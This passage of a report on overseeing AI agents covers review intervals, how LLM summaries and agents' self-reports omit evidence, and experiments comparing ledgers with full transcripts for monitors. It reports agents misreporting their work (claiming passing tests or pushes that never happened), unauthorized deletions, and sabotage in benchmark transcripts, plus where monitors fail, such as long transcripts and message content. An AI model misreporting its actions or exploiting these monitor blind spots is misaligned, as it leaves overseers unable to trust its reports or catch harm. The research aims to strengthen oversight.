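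If events are ten times rarer, the best interval rises to 10 days, only about three times as long, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the event rate. Moderate errors in choosing the interval add little to the total cost. For example, an interval twice as long as the best one raises it by only 25%. The review lag doesn't affect the best interval, but each day of lag adds $100 a day to the cost in the original example.

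The cost c covers only what the company pays again for every review, such as the cost of calling a team together. Reading a given log costs about the same whenever it is done, so if reviewers will read the log anyway, that cost does not affect how often they should review. Automated monitors can review more often because each review costs less to start. If starting a review costs $5 instead of $500, the best interval in the example falls from 3.2 days to less than eight hours.

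#### Sudden, irreversible harm

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, so that finding it a day earlier always saves a day's worth. A stolen customer database or a published bioweapon recipe does not work like this. Suppose instead that an event causes a single loss H unless reviewers find it within the window. For intervals of at least w − L, the cost per day becomes

c/T + rH × (1 − (w − L)/T) = rH + (c − rH(w − L))/T

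This expression has no minimum at an intermediate interval. If rH(w − L) is larger than c, shortening the interval helps until it reaches w − L, where reviewers catch every event in time. If rH(w − L) is smaller than c, preventing this harm does not justify any reviews.

With a loss of $1 million, the same event rate of 0.02 a day, and a window one day longer than the lag, rH(w − L) is $20,000. This is far more than the $500 cost of a review, so the company should review daily. Reviewing every 3.2 days, as the square-root formula recommends, would prevent only about 32% of the losses. If events were ten times rarer, the company should still review daily, although the square-root formula would give an interval of 10 days.

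When the lag is as long as the window, no review interval is short enough to prevent the loss, so the company needs to shorten the lag or block the action before it runs.

#### An unknown event rate

Both calculations depend on the event rate r, which is difficult to measure for rare misbehavior. If each of the company's five weekly bad sessions did $5,000 of harm a day until discovery, and a review cost $500, the best interval would be about 13 hours. But if the company found no bad sessions in a sample of 5,000 logs, it could conclude only that the weekly number is probably between zero and 60. At 60 a week, the best interval would be under four hours, and at zero there would be no reason to review.

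The estimate of r also depends on how many events the reviews find. Reviewers who find only a quarter of the events, and do not correct for the rest, will underestimate r by a factor of four and choose an interval twice as long as the best one. That error is tolerable, but underestimating r a hundredfold makes the interval ten times too long and raises the total cost about fivefold. If the company samples less because events seem rare, it will find even fewer of them and may take this as confirmation that they are rare.

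For sudden harm, a company can set the time between reviews without knowing r. The window depends on facts such as how long backups last or how quickly customers install updates, and the company can measure its own review lag. It needs r only to decide whether the reviews are worth their cost, and a rough upper limit on r may be enough if the possible loss is very large.

### Checking an agent during its work

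The interval between reviews can also be measured in steps within a session. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how often a monitor should check a coding agent while it works. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent succeeds on an issue if its code passes the project's tests. At each check, the monitor read the agent's recent steps and added advice for it to follow.

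The agent, running GPT-5-mini, had solved 145 of the tasks without a monitor and failed the other 155. Wang and colleagues then ran it on all 300 with a check every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the 155 tasks it had failed, it solved 37 (23.87%) with a check every 3 steps and 22 (14.19%) with a check every 15. Of the 145 it had already solved, it solved at least 88.28% at every interval. On those 145 tasks, the longest interval reduced token use by about a third, from 450,000 to 300,000 per task.

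This fits the idea that checks help most when something is going wrong, but other factors explain part of the effect. The monitor ran GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the agent's, so more frequent checks also gave the agent more help with the task. Some of the 155 failed runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without a monitor.

Wang and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive schedule, also called Cadence. The first check comes after five steps. If the agent is on track or has made only minor mistakes, the monitor gives advice, lets the next action run and extends the interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed action, tells the agent to try again and resets the interval to five. An agent that stays on track is checked at steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45 and 60, half as often as it would be if the monitor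 checked every five steps.

Cadence raised the success rate of an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17% without a monitor to 42.33%. To isolate the effect of the schedule, Wang and colleagues also combined the same two kinds of intervention with fixed intervals.

| Schedule | Tasks solved | Checks per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
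| Adaptive, starting at 5 | 42.33% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |
| Every 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |

Checking every three steps solved slightly more tasks than the adaptive schedule, though the difference was not statistically significant. The adaptive schedule achieved about the same result with less than half as many checks. Its nine-point lead over checking every seven steps may come partly from starting earlier, because an adaptive schedule that started at seven steps solved only 36%.

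The study measured whether agents completed their tasks, so it does not show how often a monitor should check for misconduct. A failing coding agent often gives many signs, such as repeating an unsuccessful fix, and a monitor that misses the first sign can catch a later one. But an unauthorized deletion may take a single step in a session that otherwise looks healthy, which is when Cadence would be checking least often. Between steps 60 and 77, for example, it examines only one of 17 proposed actions before they run, so it would have about a 6% chance of blocking a harmful command at a random point there.

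Some runs also end before the first check. This accounted for 23 of the 284 failures that Wang and colleagues analyzed, all with an agent called Moatless that can make several tool calls per step. They suggest also taking the number of tool calls into account. For misconduct, a company could also check every action of certain dangerous kinds, regardless of the schedule.

### More frequent inspections of factories

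Outside AI, a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of more frequent inspections. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which had too few inspectors for the number of polluting plants. According to J-PAL's short account of the design, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 plants to extra inspections, so the regulator could not choose which plants got them. Each of the 481 plants was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year in total.

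The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, since the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. When the regulator decided which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants.

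The experiment measured how plants responded to inspections, but an agent that makes an honest mistake may not respond to the review schedule at all. The result about targeting is easier to apply. A company that can double its number of reviews could give all of the extra ones to agents with access to live systems, instead of halving the interval for everyone. Under the square-root formula, reviewing one group ten times as often as another is justified if the first group's expected harm per day is a hundred times as high.

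### How long frauds last

In ACFE's 2026 fraud report, frauds that went undetected for longer had larger median losses. The typical case lasted 12 months before detection. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The median was $100,000 for frauds lasting 7 to 12 months, and $1.115 million for the 5% that lasted more than five years. ACFE estimates the typical rate of loss at $9,400 a month.

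Organizations that used surprise audits had a median fraud duration of 8 months and a median loss of $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 for those that did not. Organizations that actively monitored their data had similar figures, at 9 months and $70,000.

These are associations, and part of the pattern may have another explanation. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and cost $50,000. Senior people can probably steal more and hide it for longer, so some of the long frauds would have been expensive even if investigators had found them early. Organizations that hold surprise audits may also be better run in other ways. Small businesses had the highest median losses of any size group, and they use such audits much less often than larger ones.

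The sample also includes only discovered frauds. ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) notes that some frauds remain undetected and that organizations do not formally report all the detected ones. The 2026 report covers cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so its figures omit any fraud still undiscovered at the end of that period, however long it had lasted.

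## What a summary keeps and what it leaves out

Reviewing logs promptly is of little use if the reviewer works from a summary that is missing the evidence. The language model that writes the summary can leave out an event or replace it with one that did not happen.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

A summary is unfaithful if it contains a statement that the source does not support. Medical researchers usually call this a hallucination. An omission is something the reader needed to know that the summary leaves out. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so deciding whether a gap is an error requires judging what matters.

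If an agent deletes saved data the user wanted to keep, the summary "The user approved the deletion" would be unfaithful, because the user never approved it. "The agent completed the task and cleaned up the session" would be true, but it would omit the one fact a reviewer needed, which is that the agent deleted data the user wanted.

When misbehavior is rare, a summary that omits a real offense is usually worse than one that invents an offense. A reviewer who reads about an invented offense can open the transcript and see that it didn't happen, losing only some time, but nobody has a reason to open the transcript when the summary leaves a real offense out. An invented reassurance, such as a claim that the user approved the action, can hide an offense just as well as an omission, but a reviewer can at least check that claim against the log.

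Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omitted fact leaves no text to inspect. According to Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) in *OmitEHR*, finding an omission means going through the source, deciding which facts matter, and checking whether the summary covers them. For an average agent transcript, this means doing the four hours of reading that the summary was supposed to save. Older automatic measures of faithfulness, such as FactCC (2020) and AlignScore (2023), mainly test whether the source supports what the summary contains, so a summary that leaves out the bad act could get a perfect score.

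Some errors make a summary unfaithful and also lose evidence. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* in which a cardiologist had recorded a severe narrowing of a heart valve, but the summary called it "moderate". *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports summaries that listed drugs as given when the doctor on the phone had only been considering them or had them ready. A summary of an agent's log could make the same kind of error by changing "deleted the customer database" to "removed some records". A measurement of retention should count that change as a loss of evidence.

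### Error rates in clinical summaries

Hospitals already use language models to write visit notes and summarize patients' charts, and doctors have graded the errors by how much harm they could do.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested 18 versions of their own note-writing system, each on 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences.

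Those percentages understate the difference, because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. The average note had 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. An omission was less likely to be major than a hallucination (17% against 44%), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors rate AI drafts of notes from their own 2024 visits. Omissions were again more common overall, but the two kinds of error were about equally frequent among those the doctors rated 4 or 5 for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 5. Kahl and colleagues analyzed ten doctors' comments on chart summaries from the original 2023 version of GPT-4.

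| Study | What the numbers count | Omissions | Hallucinations | Serious omissions | Serious hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences, across 450 notes | 1,712 | 191 | 286 | 84 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with the error, out of 356 | 64 | 41 | 7 | 9 |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments, on 147 summaries | 46 | 5 | Not rated | Not rated |

Hallucinations can be nearly as common as omissions in summaries, or more common. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Lin and colleagues reported omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits and hallucinations in 42%. They rated the average error as having little potential for harm. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study in a Japanese hospital, reported 19 hallucinations,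 ten of them major, and one major omission.

The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study could notice from memory when a symptom had been left out, because they had been in the room, usually a few hours earlier. Someone who reads a summary of an agent's session normally can't do this, because they have no other knowledge of the session.

Kahl and colleagues also found omissions caused by a length limit rather than by the summarizer's judgment. Their tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output, and 27 comments concerned this limit. One doctor complained that the summary covered just two of the patient's notes. Current models accept far more text, but a log that exceeds the limit will still lose its beginning or end. Software can easily detect this by comparing the length of the log with the amount of text the summarizer received.

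### Software that looks for omissions

Lin and colleagues built a detector for omissions in summaries of patient records. As a guide to what matters, they used summaries doctors wrote before language models were common. They trained a model on records of 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor's summary would cover. To check a new summary, the detector uses these predictions to rank the sentences in the patient's record and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one, and any it leaves out are treated as possible omissions.

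They tested it on 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents. Two clinicians independently judged the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary, and both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. But the clinicians agreed on only 71 of the 141 candidates that at least one of them called a meaningful omission.

The study could not measure recall, because clinicians would have had to read each patient's full record of about 580 sentences to find the omissions the detector missed. Its method would also be hard to apply to rare misbehavior, because a company has few past summaries of bad sessions to learn from, while doctors have been summarizing hospital stays for decades. A model trained on summaries of routine coding work would probably rank a delete command as routine.

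Karkehabadi and colleagues detect omissions by changing one fact in the source, for example "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and measuring how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If the summary contains the fact, its probability should drop. They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, one that included the fact and one that omitted it. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random summary that omits the fact as more suspicious than a random one that includes it. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model, while the best checker that only compared texts scored 0.640.

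Part of that signal came from wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The test also requires someone to choose which fact to check, and a reviewer who could already identify the bad act in a session would not need the test. It could still be useful with planted cases, where the company knows what the summary should contain.

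### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic launched Claude's ability to operate a computer, and in February 2025 it described how it monitors that use. A single interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The system first condenses each interaction into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. A model then combines the summaries of a user's interactions into a report on the different kinds of use and the harm they might do.

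The instructions define tiers of harm, with examples for each, and the model assigns a tier as it summarizes. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide what people should look at. The model also has instructions to flag clearly harmful use that fits none of the definitions, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Each report on a user cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they then read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

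Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated them on a four-point scale. Sumers and colleagues report that 96% were accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm. The summarizer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may well do better.

A summarizer with high average completeness may keep all, some or none of the rare bad acts. If 1 session in 20,000 is bad, a summarizer that describes every harmless session perfectly but always leaves out the bad act would still produce complete summaries 99.995% of the time. In the running example, a summarizer with 98% completeness leaves important gaps in about 2,000 of the 100,000 weekly summaries, and these could include anywhere from none to all five of the bad sessions.

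Anthropic's sample suited the purpose better than a random one would have, because it included red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the model. But Sumers and colleagues report neither the sample's size nor separate results for harmful interactions. The system was also meant to detect harmful users. If an agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, the user's intent does not reveal this, so the deletion can appear only among the outcomes.

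Anthropic also measured how well the harm tiers for whole users agreed with human judgment. But the reviewers started from the reports and read the underlying interactions only if a report suggested a violation, so they would probably also have missed any harm that a report left out.

To estimate how often summaries keep the evidence of bad acts, a company has to summarize sessions it already knows are bad. Sixty such sessions are more informative for this purpose than thousands of ordinary ones. If the summaries kept the evidence in all 60, the company could use the rule of three to estimate that they lose it in no more than about 5% of similar cases.

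### Losses across several layers

When a system summarizes its own summaries, evidence of misbehavior reaches the final summary only if every layer keeps it, so the retention rates multiply. For example, a system might summarize each session, combine those summaries into a report on each user, and combine the reports into a weekly overview for managers. If each layer keeps 90% of the evidence that reaches it, the overview contains a given piece of evidence about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

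| Retention at each layer | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |

Assuming equal rates is probably too optimistic for the upper layers. If a user has 300 sessions, a 1,000-token report on them has about three tokens per session. The evidence survives only if the model ranks it above nearly everything else, and a vague line such as "removed old data" would be easy to drop.

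Asgari and colleagues' results suggest that an intermediate step can add many errors to a summary. When their system wrote notes directly from the consultation, the 25 notes contained 24 major omissions and 4 major hallucinations. When it first extracted facts and then wrote the notes from those facts, there were 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations. This was a single comparison with one way of extracting facts, and a better extraction step might have lost less.

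A company can avoid some of the loss by letting serious cases skip the upper layers. Anthropic's system can assign harm tiers to single interactions as well as to users. Suppose two layers each retain 90% of the evidence, and a direct flag from the first layer reaches a person in 80% of the cases where the evidence survived that layer. The person then misses surviving evidence only if the second layer drops it and the flag also fails, which happens 2% of the time if the two are independent. Overall retention rises from 81% to 88%. It can't exceed the first layer's 90% unless someone checks the original transcripts.

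Summaries lose detail, but they let the upper layers look across sessions. A model that can take in 256,000 tokens at once has room for three average transcripts or about 640 summaries of 400 tokens each. Omissions also matter much less when the harm is repeated. If a user has an agent click on the same advertiser's links in 300 sessions and the summaries mention the click only 60% of the time, the next layer still receives about 180 mentions. But if a malicious software package appears in only one session and the summary omits it, the next layer won't see it.

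### The argument that a summary can only lose information

If a summarizer works only from the transcript, everything that its summary reveals about the session was already in the transcript. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory. Let B be whether the session is bad, X the transcript and Y the summary. Then

I(B; Y) ≤ I(B; X)

where I(B; X), the mutual information, is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about B. The practical consequence is easy to prove. For any rule that flags sessions on the basis of their summaries, a reader with the transcripts could produce the same summaries and apply the same rule. The best rule for transcripts is therefore at least as good as the best rule for summaries.

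That proof assumes a reader who can use the whole transcript. A reviewer with one hour per session can read about 19,200 tokens, or 23% of an average log. If bad acts are equally likely to appear anywhere in the log and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those they read, they catch 21% of all bad acts. A 400-token summary takes just over a minute to read. If it keeps 90% of bad acts and the reviewer recognizes them at the same rate, they catch 81%. Only a reviewer with time to read more than 90% of the transcript would do better without the summary.

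A human reviewer may be more or less likely to recognize misbehavior in a summary than in the full log. An act may stand out more in a short text, or it may look harmless without its context. Language models have limited attention too, as shown by monitors that did well on short sessions but barely beat chance on long ones.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that summaries help busy readers. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries of heart failure patients' records that linked key details to the original documents. In this pilot study, physicians who used the summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. The raters of the hospital transfer call summaries complained of missing laboratory results and history but often praised the same summaries for filtering out unimportant parts of the conversation.

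Making a log easier to check can also make reviewers overconfident. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites three user studies in which people found agents' plain action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

The inequality is a good reason to keep the log, because a reader who has both the summary and the log can do at least as well as with either alone. The reader can use the summary's citations to find the relevant part of the log.

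### Summaries written before anyone knows the question

A summary is easier to write well if the summarizer knows what the reader will ask. The question "Did the agent connect to the public internet, and where in the log?" has a short answer that a reviewer can verify. Someone writing a general summary has to anticipate every later question, and even two clinicians with the same patient record disagreed about half of what a summary of it should contain.

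The heart failure summaries were built around known questions, with a fixed set of points to cover for each disease. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied used the same general prompt for everyone. They think this probably caused some of the omissions, because emergency doctors and primary care doctors look for different things.

Requiring specific items in a summary also makes gaps visible. Asgari and colleagues revised one of their prompts so that, among other changes, the model had to write "unknown" when the consultation contained no information on a point. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. For agent logs, a similar form could require entries for deletions, payments, published files and outside connections. Reviewers could then spot a blank entry, and software could check an entry of "none" against the log.

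A form covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Anthropic's instruction to flag harm outside the listed categories helps with this, but the summarizer must still recognize the harm when it writes the summary. In 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts for signs of internet access. If it had kept only general summaries, it could have found only the cases where the summarizer happened to mention internet access.

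The same difficulty affects a ledger, which is a factual record of an agent's actions that monitors later check without the transcript. How well they detect misbehavior from it depends partly on what its format requires. The company can easily keep the transcripts as well. At about four characters per token, its weekly logs come to roughly 34 gigabytes of text, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. But answering a new question from them takes a lot of computation, because a model has to reread up to 8.4 billion tokens for each week of logs.

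### The agent's own account

A summary takes the least compute when the agent writes it at the end of the session, because the agent already has the session in its context, while a separate model would have to read the log from the start. Many developers rely on these reports, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much they contain.

In a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, 5,115 had both a final report and a log of actions. In those sessions, the report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A language model given only the report recovered about a fifth of the types of action.

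These figures measure how many of the agent's actions a report leaves out, not whether it mentions the bad ones. A report that skips 58 routine steps but mentions the one deletion would score badly and still be useful to an overseer. The more worrying result is that the share of actions left out gave little sign of trouble. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

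Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans that agents had stated during their work. Reports resembled the log when agents had followed their plans, but the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. Departures were common and mostly innocent, and agents abandoned 28% of planned steps on average. But an unauthorized act is also a departure from the stated plan, so a report that resembles the plan more than the log could hide the act even if the agent did not intend to deceive.

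Some reports were wrong. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", though the log showed only file reads and text searches. In another, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository but had not. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described online, classified 679 of them, or 10.3%, as agents misreporting their own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often false reports occur per session, and it leaves out every false report that the user believed.

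A separate summarizer does not start with the agent's mistaken beliefs, but it can pick them up from the agent's reasoning, as Anthropic's monitors did when an agent insisted that its surroundings were simulated. To reduce this risk, a company could give the summarizer only the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results. That would remove the agent's excuses, but it would also remove any admissions and explanations.

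Separate models can also accept claims that the log does not support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to judge whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found 63 of the claims unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. Because they chose the 99 to cover each type of verdict, the numbers do not measure how often agents' claims are false in general.

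They recommend that review tools link each claimed result to the action that verified it and mark any result without one. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning, since the log contained no test run. Finding omissions requires starting from the log and checking what the report leaves out. In their data, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, so software could attach the complete list to each report, regardless of what the agent included.

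## Experiments comparing summaries with full logs

Researchers have given language models the same sessions in full and in shortened form to test whether summaries help monitors more than omitting evidence hurts them.

### How the experiments work

Researchers start with transcripts whose correct verdicts they know. One monitor reads the full transcript, another reads a shorter record of it, and each rates how suspicious the session is, for example from 1 to 10. These experiments grew out of research on using a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one.

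The usual measure is AUC, the same statistic as the AUROC used earlier for detecting omissions. Here it compares the suspicion scores s of a random bad session and a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(s_bad > s_harmless) + ½ P(s_bad = s_harmless)

Suppose two bad sessions score 8 and 3, and two harmless ones score 3 and 1. There are four ways to pair a bad session with a harmless one. The monitor ranks three of these pairs correctly and ties on the fourth, which counts as half, so its AUC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on the score at which a company flags a session, so it is convenient for comparing monitors that use the scale differently.

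### The ledger study

A company may adopt a new rule after it has already stored months of logs. Checking the old sessions would normally mean rereading every transcript for each new rule. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid this repeated rereading. A writer model reads each transcript once and produces a ledger of what the agent did. The writer isn't given the rules that the company will check later, and it is instructed to record facts without judging them. A reader model then receives one rule and the ledger, but not the transcript, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score.

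The experiments compared two kinds of ledger. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions that changed something and a list of the user's explicit constraints. The narrative ledger describes every action in chronological order, with its target, amount and outcome, in about 1,100 tokens of prose.

The 900 transcripts came in equal numbers from three public benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, agents handle tasks such as email, travel bookings and payments, and in half of the transcripts the agent also completed a harmful side task. The SHADE-Arena transcripts had a median length of 27,800 tokens. The other two benchmarks, τ-bench and τ²-bench, consist of much shorter customer service sessions for airlines, shops and a phone company.

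Some rules banned a single action, such as completing a purchase. Others reworded these rules without naming the software tools. A third kind required the reader to combine several facts, as in a rule against emailing anyone whose address the user had not mentioned. Scripts computed the correct answers from the tool results. Nagarajan and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter (12B) version of Google's Gemma 4 as both writer and reader, and also had a 31B version read the full transcripts.

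| Rules | Narrative ledger, 12B reader | Structured ledger, 12B reader | Full transcript, 12B reader | Full transcript, 31B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, one action | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | 0.891 | 0.862 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts | 0.777 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, one action | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, reworded | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
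| τ-bench, several facts | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| τ²-bench, one action | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| τ²-bench, reworded | 0.966 | 0.917 | 0.816 | 0.969 |

The 12B reader did significantly better with the narrative ledger than with the full transcript on four of the eight sets, with no significant difference on the other four. The 31B model did better than the ledger on some sets, such as the τ-bench rules that required counting orders and adding up amounts.

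The ledger's lead on SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts comes mostly from one rule, which bans emailing people the user had not mentioned. The ledger scored 0.840 on that rule, compared with 0.591 for the 12B model reading everything and 0.630 for the 31B model. On the other three rules, it scored about the same as the 12B model or slightly higher.

The ledger reader also responded to the rule, not just to how suspicious a session looked. When the researchers edited a rule so that the correct verdict changed, the ledger reader judged both versions correctly in 88% of cases. The 12B model reading full transcripts did so in 60% of cases, and the 31B model in 92%.

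A ledger may help mainly because it lists the agent's actions before anyone judges them. When Nagarajan and colleagues made the 12B model list the relevant actions in the full transcript before deciding, its scores no longer differed significantly from the ledger's, excluding checks that ran out of output space. But this method required the model to read the whole transcript and make a new list for every rule.

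### What the better ledgers kept

Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions in SHADE-Arena that involved an identifiable recipient, amount or file. The narrative ledgers kept that detail with its action 71% of the time, and the structured ledgers only 30%. Training the writer on examples from a stronger model raised the rate for structured ledgers to 57%. Most of the losses came from grouping repeated actions. An entry such as "ten tickets booked" leaves out the prices, so a reader can't use it to check spending against a limit.

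The wording of the request matters too. When the researchers asked the same model for a concise factual summary, readers scored 0.743 on SHADE-Arena's one-action rules, compared with 0.882 for the narrative ledger. The summaries' tighter length limit probably accounts for part of the difference. With an earlier version of the narrative ledger that stopped at 1,600 tokens, readers scored 0.818, and 61 of the 100 ledgers broke off mid-sentence.

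A simple script can sometimes replace the summary writer. A script that listed each tool call with its names, amounts and dates scored 0.963 on τ-bench's one-action rules, the highest of any method. It had an advantage because the text given to the models left out the tool calls for half of those transcripts. But the script omitted the user's messages, and it scored 0.496, no better than guessing, on the τ-bench rules that combine several facts.

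The 12B model did worse when the full action log was added to the narrative ledger, although in theory adding the log should never hurt. Its score fell from 0.777 to 0.691 on SHADE-Arena's rules about several facts, and from 0.920 to 0.789 on τ-bench's reworded rules. Putting the log before the ledger recovered about half of the loss. A company using small monitors may therefore do better to keep the log for a second reader than to add it to every check.

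### Where the ledgers did worse

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the ledgers on 159 transcripts of agents operating a computer, some of which contained sabotage. The model scored 0.770 when it read the narrative ledger and 0.896 when it read the full transcript. These transcripts consisted mostly of file contents and command outputs, much of which the ledgers omitted. The researchers examined 20 cases of sabotage that the model caught in the full transcript but missed in the structured ledger. The ledger lacked the evidence in eight cases, and the model overlooked evidence that the ledger contained in six. The other six misses had various causes.

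Adding the full action log raised the narrative ledger's score to 0.878. This was the only test in which adding the log helped, but doing so removed the reduction in length, since the log made up almost 90% of the transcript.

Ledgers also did badly on rules about message content. One such rule banned sending someone's private information to anyone else, and another banned transactions or data sharing that the user had not requested. The narrative ledger averaged 0.559 across these two rules, barely above chance, compared with 0.685 for the full transcript. Of the 43 transcripts that broke the privacy rule, the ledger reader gave 36 the lowest possible suspicion score. A ledger entry can accurately record that an agent emailed a colleague but omit that the email contained a patient's medical details.

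In the phone company sessions, customers could change settings themselves, and the ledgers often did not record who had made a change. This caused false alarms on a rule against the agent turning on roaming. In 14 sessions that complied with the rule, the narrative ledger mentioned a change the customer had made without saying who made it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these sessions and none of the other 247 that complied.

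These weaknesses matter for rare misbehavior because a company is unlikely to have a precise rule for every serious act. When the monitors had only a general description of sabotage, the 31B model reading full transcripts did best on all three sets of transcripts. On SHADE-Arena it scored 0.751, compared with 0.680 for the 12B model reading full transcripts and 0.560 for the 12B model reading structured ledgers. Good results on explicit rules therefore do not show that a ledger is enough to find misbehavior nobody anticipated.

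### What a reusable record costs

Writing a ledger requires reading the whole transcript once, so a ledger saves tokens only if the company uses it again. On SHADE-Arena, writing one took about 31,900 tokens and each later check took 2,100, while each check of a full transcript took 30,100. The totals for k separate checks, in thousands of tokens, are

Ledger: 31.9 + 2.1k

Full transcript: 30.1k

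A single check takes 34,000 tokens with a ledger and 30,100 without one. Two checks already take fewer tokens with the ledger, and eight take about 48,800, roughly a fifth of the 240,400 needed without it.

The saving depends on the rules arriving one at a time, because a company that already has all its rules can check them together in one reading. In a separate test, Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into a single call. Reading the full transcript then cost about the same as using a structured ledger and was about as accurate.

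In the running example, checking a week's logs against a new rule means rereading 8.4 billion tokens. Reading ledgers instead would take about 210 million tokens, a fortieth as many, if the ledgers were as short as the ones in the study. But the agents' sessions are three times as long as SHADE-Arena's, so ledgers of that length would probably leave out more.

If the writer leaves a fact out of the ledger, every later check of that session lacks it too, so checking many rules against one ledger does not provide independent chances to notice it. Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original transcripts and having a person consult them before any decision with serious consequences.

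### Whether long transcripts weaken monitors

Short records would have a further advantage if length itself made monitors worse. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened transcripts of an agent paying a user's debts by adding harmless email and file searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens. Each bad transcript differed from its harmless partner only in the violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored the transcripts from 1 to 5.

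Yang and colleagues measured the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the bad transcripts minus that of the harmless ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read full transcripts, the gap shrank to almost zero for those longer than 50,000 tokens. When one model call first extracted the relevant facts into a ledger and a second judged only the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation.

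They preferred the gap to AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor that gives every harmless session a 4 and every bad one a 5 has a perfect AUC, but a company that escalates everything scoring 4 or more would escalate every session.

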